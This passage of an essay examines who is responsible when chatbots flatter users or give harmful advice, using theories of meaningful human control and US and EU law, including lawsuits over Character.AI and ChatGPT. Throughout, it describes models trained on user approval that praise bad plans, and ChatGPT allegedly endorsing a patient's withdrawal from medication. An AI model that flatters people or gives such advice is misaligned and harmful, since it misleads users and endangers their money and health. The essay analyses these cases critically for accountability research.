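The company's choice of reward affects the praise about four times as much as the plan's quality does, so a model can closely follow its maker's commercial reasons while mostly ignoring the reasons that matter to the user.

If the company changed its mind, the released chatbot would not change until someone retrained it or rewrote its instructions. This delay doesn't undermine the test, because the system includes the people who do that work. A more serious difficulty is that the figures would be the same if the company had rewarded approval in good faith, as a sign of usefulness. The model tracks the company's interest in return visits only if the company would keep rewarding approval after learning that this favoured bad advice.

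Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a military commander who knows that her weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. They hold that she meets both conditions for meaningful human control, because the weapon responds to her reasons, bad as they are, and she knows what she is doing. By the same reasoning, a company that deliberately uses its chatbot to flatter people has meaningful control of it. This is a reason to blame the company, which can't say that the chatbot acted against its wishes.

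The careful developer's case differs because its model's praise tracked neither the shop owner's reasons nor the developer's. The growth company's model responded to users' reasons even though nobody at the company knew what the borrowed scoring system rewarded, which shows that good advice doesn't require control by the company that gives it.

### Near and distant reasons

The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons a system should follow. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, arrange reasons by how closely they influence what a system does. A driver who turns right may intend to leave the motorway, plan to get home, and hope to be well rested for work the next day. Traffic laws and a society's values are more distant still. Designers, companies and states can therefore share control of a car with its driver, if the car responds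 to their reasons.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply this to a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road. The car responded well to the driver's near reasons, since it would have slowed down if he had braked. It did not respond to his more distant plan to arrive safely, because it didn't detect the lorry or recognise that he wasn't going to intervene. It could, for instance, have slowed down and stopped when he ignored its warnings.

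The shop owner also has near and distant reasons. He wants to hear that his idea is good, and he wants to keep his savings. The praise served only the first wish, so a company can't answer his complaint by saying that its model gives users what they want. Adding a setting that makes the chatbot more critical wouldn't help much either, because the people who most need criticism may not suspect that they need it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio similarly argue that more human intervention in driving a car doesn't always mean more meaningful control.

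For example, they suggest a rule under which a system follows a near reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distant one. In one of their stories, a man called John tries to drive past an accident on his way home. His car pulls over and tells him to get out and help, because the legal duty to rescue is more distant than his plan to go home. A chatbot that followed this rule would mention the missing customers even to a man who had asked only for encouragement.

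But a more distant reason is not necessarily more important. A company's target for daily users is also more distant than a user's wish for an answer, so under the same rule the target could override the wish. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio present the rule as one possible policy. They accept that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a system should track, and that their scale doesn't resolve the disagreement.

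### What moves people and what counts in favour

Herman Veluwenkamp identifies another ambiguity. The word "reason" may mean a motivating reason, which is what moves someone to act, or a normative reason, which is a fact that counts for or against acting. For example, a man may open a shop because he believes that his street is busy. That belief is his motivating reason, but the fact that few people walk past is a normative reason against opening the shop, whether or not he knows it.

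In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that tracking should concern normative reasons, because guidance control does. An addict acts on motivating reasons whenever he takes a drug, since he craves it and believes it will satisfy the craving, but we say he lacks control because he can't act on the good reasons he has to stop. The normative reading also accounts better for flattery. If a chatbot tracked the shop owner's motivating reasons, it would agree that his street is busy simply because he believes it, which would be sycophancy.

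The normative reading can make it harder to assign responsibility, however. According to utilitarians, whatever makes the world better is a reason for everyone. The prospect of a man losing his savings would then be as much a reason for the engineer as for the manager, so we could not tell which of them was responsible by learning whether a chatbot tracked this reason. One could reply that some reasons belong to particular people, or go back to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone. Veluwenkamp prefers to assign responsibility using the tracing condition alone, without the tracking condition.

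This seems the best solution, partly because it handles the commander's case. Her weapon does not respond to the strongest reasons against the attack, so on the normative reading she lacks meaningful control of it, but that doesn't excuse her. Nor does a lack of such control excuse a company that deliberately flatters people. The tracking condition is better suited to describing what is wrong with a model than to assigning blame, which depends on what people understood and did.

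In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) reply to Veluwenkamp differently, arguing that people acquire reasons by occupying roles. The head of a research group has a duty to make time for her students because she supervises them, even if everyone has some reason to want the students to do well. An AI system that handles her messages should track this duty, which her neighbour does not share.

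Baum and colleagues admit that their reply works only where somebody has such a role. The owner of a business-advice website does, because she has offered to advise people. The maker of a general chatbot may say that it only supplies software and doesn't advise anyone. That claim is hard to believe if the company advertises the chatbot for business advice, or knows that many people use it that way and trains it to answer them.

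### Who understands both the model and their own responsibility?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a military example in which nobody meets the tracing condition. The programmers know the limits of a weapon but assume that commanders will take care of how they use it. The commanders know that they are responsible but overestimate the weapon, because they lack training and experience. There is a responsibility gap because no single person understands both the weapon's limits and their own responsibility for its use.

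The same could happen at the company behind the shop owner's chatbot. An engineer knows that the approval signal rewards flattery but thinks the release is someone else's decision. The manager who approves the release expects to answer for it, but the high ratings have convinced her that the model gives sound advice. Together they understand everything they need to, and a short conversation might have prevented the flattery.

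Companies may also try to pass responsibility to users. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe carmakers who know the limits of their driving systems but use the terms and conditions to have drivers accept responsibility for accidents. A driver may take that responsibility seriously and still overestimate the car. The usual notice that a chatbot can make mistakes has the same weakness.

Whether the tracing condition is met depends on how we read "in the position to understand". If the manager could easily have tested the model with a few hopeless plans, she was in a position to understand its flattery, even though she never did so. Read literally, the condition is then met, but she was still negligent. In the careful developer's case, no reasonable team would have thought to look for the flaw, so arguably nobody was in a position to understand it. Whether a company meets the condition therefore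 doesn't settle whether it is to blame.

### Releasing what nobody understood

A company can be at fault for a failure to meet the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot who relies on a system that steers aircraft away from collisions. Before flying, he ought to check that the system will let him do what he should in an emergency, or have someone check for him. If he could have done this and didn't, he may be responsible for a later collision, even though he can no longer prevent it. The designers have a duty not to make such checks unduly difficult. If the pilot did his part, responsibility may lie with designers who did not properly understand their own system.

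By the same reasoning, a company that releases a chatbot nobody understands could be to blame, and its ignorance would count against it rather than excuse it. This seems to close the responsibility gap, but it assumes that the company had a duty not to release what nobody understood. Matthias could object that nobody fully understands any learning machine and that society won't give such machines up.

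If the duty requires full understanding, every developer of a language model breaks it, however careful, and calling one careless no longer distinguishes it from the others. If the duty requires only the understanding that reasonable tests would provide, we still have to ask what those tests were and whether the company ran them. We can't answer these questions from the tracing condition alone, so it can't close the gap without an independent account of what developers owe to users.

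The argument works better against a company that knew nobody understood its model, because that company can't say it didn't realise an inquiry was due. If it decided against one, it is at fault even by Rosen's stricter standard.

Suppose this company ran no tests and released exactly the same model as the careful developer. Its fault lies in releasing the model without the good grounds that the careful developer had for thinking it fit to advise people. The company could object that testing would have made no difference, because no reasonable test would have revealed the flattery. But the release did make a difference, and bad advice is just what one risks by offering people an adviser that nobody has examined.

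Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that tracing should ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent harm, as well as identify who is to blame after an accident. Before each release of a chatbot, a company could ask who knows what the model tends to do and expects to be held responsible for it. If the company can't name anyone, it has a good reason to delay the release.

### Four properties and what they would ask of a developer

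The two conditions are too abstract for an engineer to build from. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes four properties that are more practical, and illustrates them with automated cars and software that scores job applicants. A chatbot developer could apply them as follows.

1. An explicit moral domain. Makers of automated cars specify the conditions in which a car can drive itself. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add what a system ought to do, since a hammer can injure someone but that is not an acceptable use of it. A chatbot developer would have to decide, for example, whether its model may encourage a man to spend his savings before asking about his sales, and then make the model keep to that decision.
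2. Compatible representations. People and the system need compatible pictures of the task and of one another's limits. A car becomes dangerous if the driver thinks the car is in charge while the car leaves control to him. The shop owner takes the chatbot's reply for an assessment, although training favoured encouragement. The developer would have to find out what users think they are getting, and check that raters share their idea of a good answer.
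3. Ability and authority. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. If a company makes a tester responsible for flattery, she needs the power to delay a release as well as the time and tools to find the flattery.
4. Links between people and outcomes. Anyone who makes a morally important decision should know at the time that they are responsible for it, and investigators should later be able to identify the decisions behind an outcome. The developer would record who chose each reward, who approved the release, and what they knew.

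The records would be especially useful to someone trying to prove carelessness. With both OpenAI and Meta, the difference between negligence and disregard depended on what the people who approved a release or a rule had known. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that these links may require more than the original tracing condition. A company might also worry that its records would be used against it, but the same records would give careful staff some protection by showing what they had tested and whom they had warned.

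Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider the properties necessary but not sufficient. Each is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the case. They also concede that meaningful control doesn't stop people from designing an unethical system on purpose. A company could keep excellent records, give its staff all the authority they need, and still decide to flatter people, in which case the records would be evidence of disregard.

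### Control before the system acts

Baum and colleagues argue that older ideas of oversight are poorly suited to AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own. If a person has to approve each step, there is little point in using an agent. If she reviews only the overall pattern, she may discover the harm too late. In their main example, a research leader's AI secretary declines a series of meetings, each for a sensible reason. Over the week, most of the declined meetings are with students who need supervision, but no single refusal would have revealed this.

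Flattery is also a pattern, but a chatbot's developer can test for it before the chatbot is released and anyone loses savings. The criticism of reviewing patterns is therefore more serious for agents that act in the world than for chatbots that give advice.

Baum and colleagues propose that the person in charge of an agent, whom they call the principal, should write down a "normative agenda" before the agent starts work. The agenda covers the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh, and the conditions under which it must hand a decision to a human. The principal later inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. If no mechanism makes the agent respond to the agenda, the principal has only stated her intentions. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI had no release test that could enforce its published rule against sycophancy.

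They also argue that a principal must answer for what the agent does even if she was not at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. Kiener had suggested that people can take on answerability voluntarily, but here it comes with the role of principal. This would give the shop owner someone to question even if the developer had been careful. Since the obligation to answer doesn't depend on fault, it would not show that the developer had been careless.

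It also matters who counts as the principal. In the secretary example, the principal is the person who uses the agent. If we applied this directly to the chatbot, the shop owner might have to answer for the advice it gave him. He chose to ask the question, but the company chose the rewards and the standing instructions, and only the company could test how the model treated other people's plans. Whoever sets the terms on which a system works should answer for them, and here that was mainly the company.

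## How law names the party at fault

To recover his savings, the shop owner would have to sue a person or a company, because a court can't order a chatbot to pay. How much he would have to prove about the defendant's knowledge or intentions depends on the kind of claim, and some claims require no such proof. The best-known American chatbot cases concern deaths rather than lost savings, and two of them show how lawyers trace a chatbot's replies to the people who made it.

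### Two lawsuits and the people they name

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using the companion app Character.AI. He became attached to one of its characters, and in February 2024 he killed himself moments after exchanging messages with it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google, their former employer. The *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida sets out her allegations, which the judge had to assume were true when deciding whether the case could continue.

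Garcia challenged choices about the app's design and release. She alleged that the app did not check users' ages and that its characters imitated human hesitation and often insisted they were real people. She also alleged that the founders had built an earlier chatbot at Google, that Google had refused to release it on safety grounds, and that the founders then left to start their own company.

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents are suing three OpenAI companies and Sam Altman, along with up to ten employees and ten investors whose names they don't yet know. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed in October 2025, alleges that these employees bypassed safety testing or overrode advice to delay the launch of GPT-4o. Plaintiffs can thus accuse the people who made a particular decision before learning who they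 are.

Adam's parents allege that OpenAI cut testing short to meet a launch date in May 2024. They also allege that, five days before the launch, it replaced a rule requiring ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm with an instruction not to "change or quit the conversation". In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death, blamed misuse of ChatGPT, and said the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

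The rule change is weaker evidence of disregard than the parents suggest. The old guideline, as they quote it, covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, not every discussion of suicide. The new one also included an instruction for ChatGPT to encourage people to seek support. Someone could have written it because they sincerely believed a chatbot shouldn't turn away a person in crisis, so a court would need evidence of why OpenAI made the change.

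The allegation about testing is stronger evidence of negligence. The parents infer from a later OpenAI document that the company had tested GPT-4o on self-harm with single questions, on which it scored 100%. When OpenAI later tested it in longer conversations, the score fell to 73.5%. After the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that some safeguards might fail in long conversations (Los Angeles Times, 2025). A company that expects people to have long conversations with its chatbot has an obvious reason to test it in such conversations before release.

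### What each claim requires

The following table draws on the Florida order and on the Raines' account of California law.

| Claim | What the plaintiff must prove about knowledge or intention |
|---|---|
| Strict liability for a defective design | Nothing |
| Strict liability for failure to warn (California) | Scientific and technical knowledge at the time made the danger known or knowable |
| Negligence | The defendant could have foreseen the risk |
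| Aiding and abetting (Florida) | The defendant actually knew of the wrongdoing |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress (Florida) | The defendant acted intentionally or recklessly |
| Punitive damages (California) | The defendant acted, for example, with "conscious disregard" for safety |

Negligence comes closest to the four questions about control, foresight, outcome and care. In Garcia's case, the judge held that the defendants had a duty to take precautions because, by releasing the app, they had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. The duty did not require anyone to have foreseen a particular boy or message.

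Aiding and abetting resembles Rosen's stricter standard, because it isn't enough that the defendant should have known. Garcia alleged that Google's own researchers had studied the dangers of its models. The judge thought this made it plausible that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. This inference seems generous to Garcia, since a company can know that its own model is dangerous without knowing what another firm has done about the danger.

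Google could also be liable as the maker of a defective component, regardless of what it knew. The judge held that publishing technology that others imitate would not make Google a component maker. But Garcia alleged that the model behind Character.AI was first built at Google, and that Google supplied computing services the app could not have existed without. If these allegations are true, a court could hold a supplier liable alongside the company that dealt with users.

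The judge dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She did so because Garcia had not alleged offensive physical contact and was neither the target of the conduct nor present when it happened. The dismissal is therefore not evidence that the defendants cared about their users.

The Raines claim that ChatGPT was defective, that OpenAI was negligent, and that OpenAI consciously disregarded young users' safety. Conscious disregard is narrower than disregard in the ordinary sense. A manager who has never considered whether users get good reasons doesn't care about them, but she may not have *consciously* disregarded a risk. She could therefore avoid punitive damages even though her thoughtlessness is blameworthy.

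### Product, service or speech

Strict product liability applies only to products, and Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. The judge treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in its design, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in it. OpenAI has made a similar argument. It called ChatGPT a "software based service" in the California litigation, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

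The distinction between design and ideas is hard to apply to flattery, because a chatbot's advice to trust one's instincts is an idea, but the decision to reward approval is part of its design. A claim that the chatbot praises plans regardless of their merits should count as a claim about design, even though the only way to prove it is to compare what the chatbot tells different people.

Character Technologies also argued that the US Constitution protects its users' right to receive the chatbot's speech. The judge allowed it to raise users' rights but was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech. She relied on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, which contrasts an algorithm that carries out its owner's decision to exclude a message with an AI tool that makes the judgement itself. If a company presents its chatbot's replies as expressing human choices, it will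 find it harder to argue that nobody there chose what the chatbot tells people.

In October 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University. It argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In a suit over the same shooting, OpenAI said it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI could have foreseen a risk without knowing his plan, but if his questions looked innocent, it may have had no reasonable precaution to take.

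### Where the American cases stood in late 2026

Garcia's case settled, so no court decided whether her allegations were true. The law professor Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like hers may give plaintiffs false hope. A judge who lets a case continue has found only that the allegations, if true, could justify a verdict.

In February 2026, a California judge grouped the Raines' case with eleven others, over the objection of Adam's parents. The order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (San Francisco County Superior Court, 2026), paused all twelve until a judge could be assigned to manage them. The grouped cases were still pending in October 2026, when lawyers filed three more suits against OpenAI. The claims in the new suits range from negligence to deliberately encouraging suicide, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI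 negligence* (2026). Evidence that OpenAI tested too little could support a negligence claim but would fall well short of proving that the company deliberately encouraged suicide.

Even when cases are grouped, plaintiffs have to connect the company's choice to each harm. In April 2026, a federal judge let a separate suit continue over a man who had killed his mother and then himself. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports the judge's reasoning that a design which contributed to one death had not necessarily contributed to the other.

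Another suit from October 2026 concerns Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy. Her parents allege that GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from her medication over about 25 days and praised her for refusing a blood test. She died in February 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, her parents point out that OpenAI's Model Spec made refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule but gave its guidance on medical advice less authority. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since discontinued the model.

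The comparison with copyright shows that OpenAI could impose firm rules, but not that a firm rule would have worked as well here. A ban on all advice about prescriptions would also keep a chatbot from warning someone not to stop taking her pills. The better evidence is about whether OpenAI could have foreseen the harm. In 2025, Georgetown Law's list of reports about GPT-4o already included a reply endorsing a user's decision to stop taking medication. If the allegations are true, OpenAI had months to take precautions against this kind of risk.

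### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has applied since February 2025 to companies that supply AI systems and to those that use them. It forbids subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban covers only techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to.

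The word "purposefully" seems to require an intention, but "or the effect" seems to remove that requirement. In its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the European Commission says a system can fall under the ban even if nobody at the company meant it to manipulate people. The Commission recognises that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because human raters favour answers that use them. This is close to Klenk's view that a technique can have a manipulative function nobody planned. However, the guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice may read the article differently.

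The shop owner's case would be difficult even on the Commission's reading. Losing one's savings is a serious harm, but a regulator would have to show that a few sentences of praise impaired his ability to decide, rather than merely encouraging him. Breaking the ban also leads to fines, not compensation. Under the Act, regulators setting a fine must consider whether the company acted intentionally or negligently, so carelessness affects the size of the fine even where it isn't needed to prove a violation.

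### The new Product Liability Directive

A different European law, Directive 2024/2853, covers compensation and replaces product liability rules from 1985. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. Makers of defective components can be liable too. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The old rules still cover earlier products, such as a chatbot released in 2025.

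Suppose the careful developer's chatbot encouraged a man to stop taking his medication, and he became ill. No reasonable team would have thought to test for the flaw, so the developer was not negligent. The directive allows a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. That defence would not apply here, because a test with informal messages would have revealed the flaw. If a court found the chatbot defective, the developer would probably have to pay even though it had done nothing wrong. Member states may restrict the defence, so the answer could vary between countries.

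The shop owner himself would get nothing under the directive, which covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not purely financial loss. American courts generally don't allow product liability claims for such losses either. He would need another kind of claim, such as one for misleading commercial practices.

### Risky agents without intentions

The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) propose a more general approach in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. Many legal rules depend on what someone intended, so a company might escape them by using a program that has no intentions. Ayres and Balkin think the law should either attribute intentions to AI programs or apply objective standards, such as reasonable care, to what they do. The people and companies that design and use the programs would be responsible. On this view, a company that replaces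 a human adviser with a chatbot should owe its customers at least as much care as before.

This would help someone like the shop owner, who can't find out what anyone at the company was thinking. But attributing intentions can hide differences that matter to blame. A common legal presumption is that people intend the foreseeable consequences of what they do. The two developers discussed earlier knowingly left flattery in their models, one to avoid discouraging people with sound plans and the other to protect its ratings. Since both foresaw the flattery, both would be presumed to have intended it, although only one disregarded its users.

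Ayres and Balkin could reply that the law needs to reduce risks and compensate victims, and that objective standards do both without a search for incriminating memos. That is a good reason to use objective standards for those purposes, but it doesn't show that a company that fails to meet one didn't care about its users.

### Paying for harm without having been careless

Liability without fault helps victims because the company that profits from a chatbot can usually bear the cost of an injury better than the victim can. It also gives every developer a reason to look for defects. But a judgment against the careful developer would not show that it had been careless. The growth company disregarded its users, yet it would owe them nothing because its chatbot harmed no one.

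Claims that don't require proof of fault may also leave the public knowing less about what happened. A plaintiff who has to prove negligence or conscious disregard must obtain records of what people at the company knew and which precautions they rejected, while one who has to prove only a defect may need little more than the product and an expert to test it. A company can compensate a family through a settlement without revealing any of those records.
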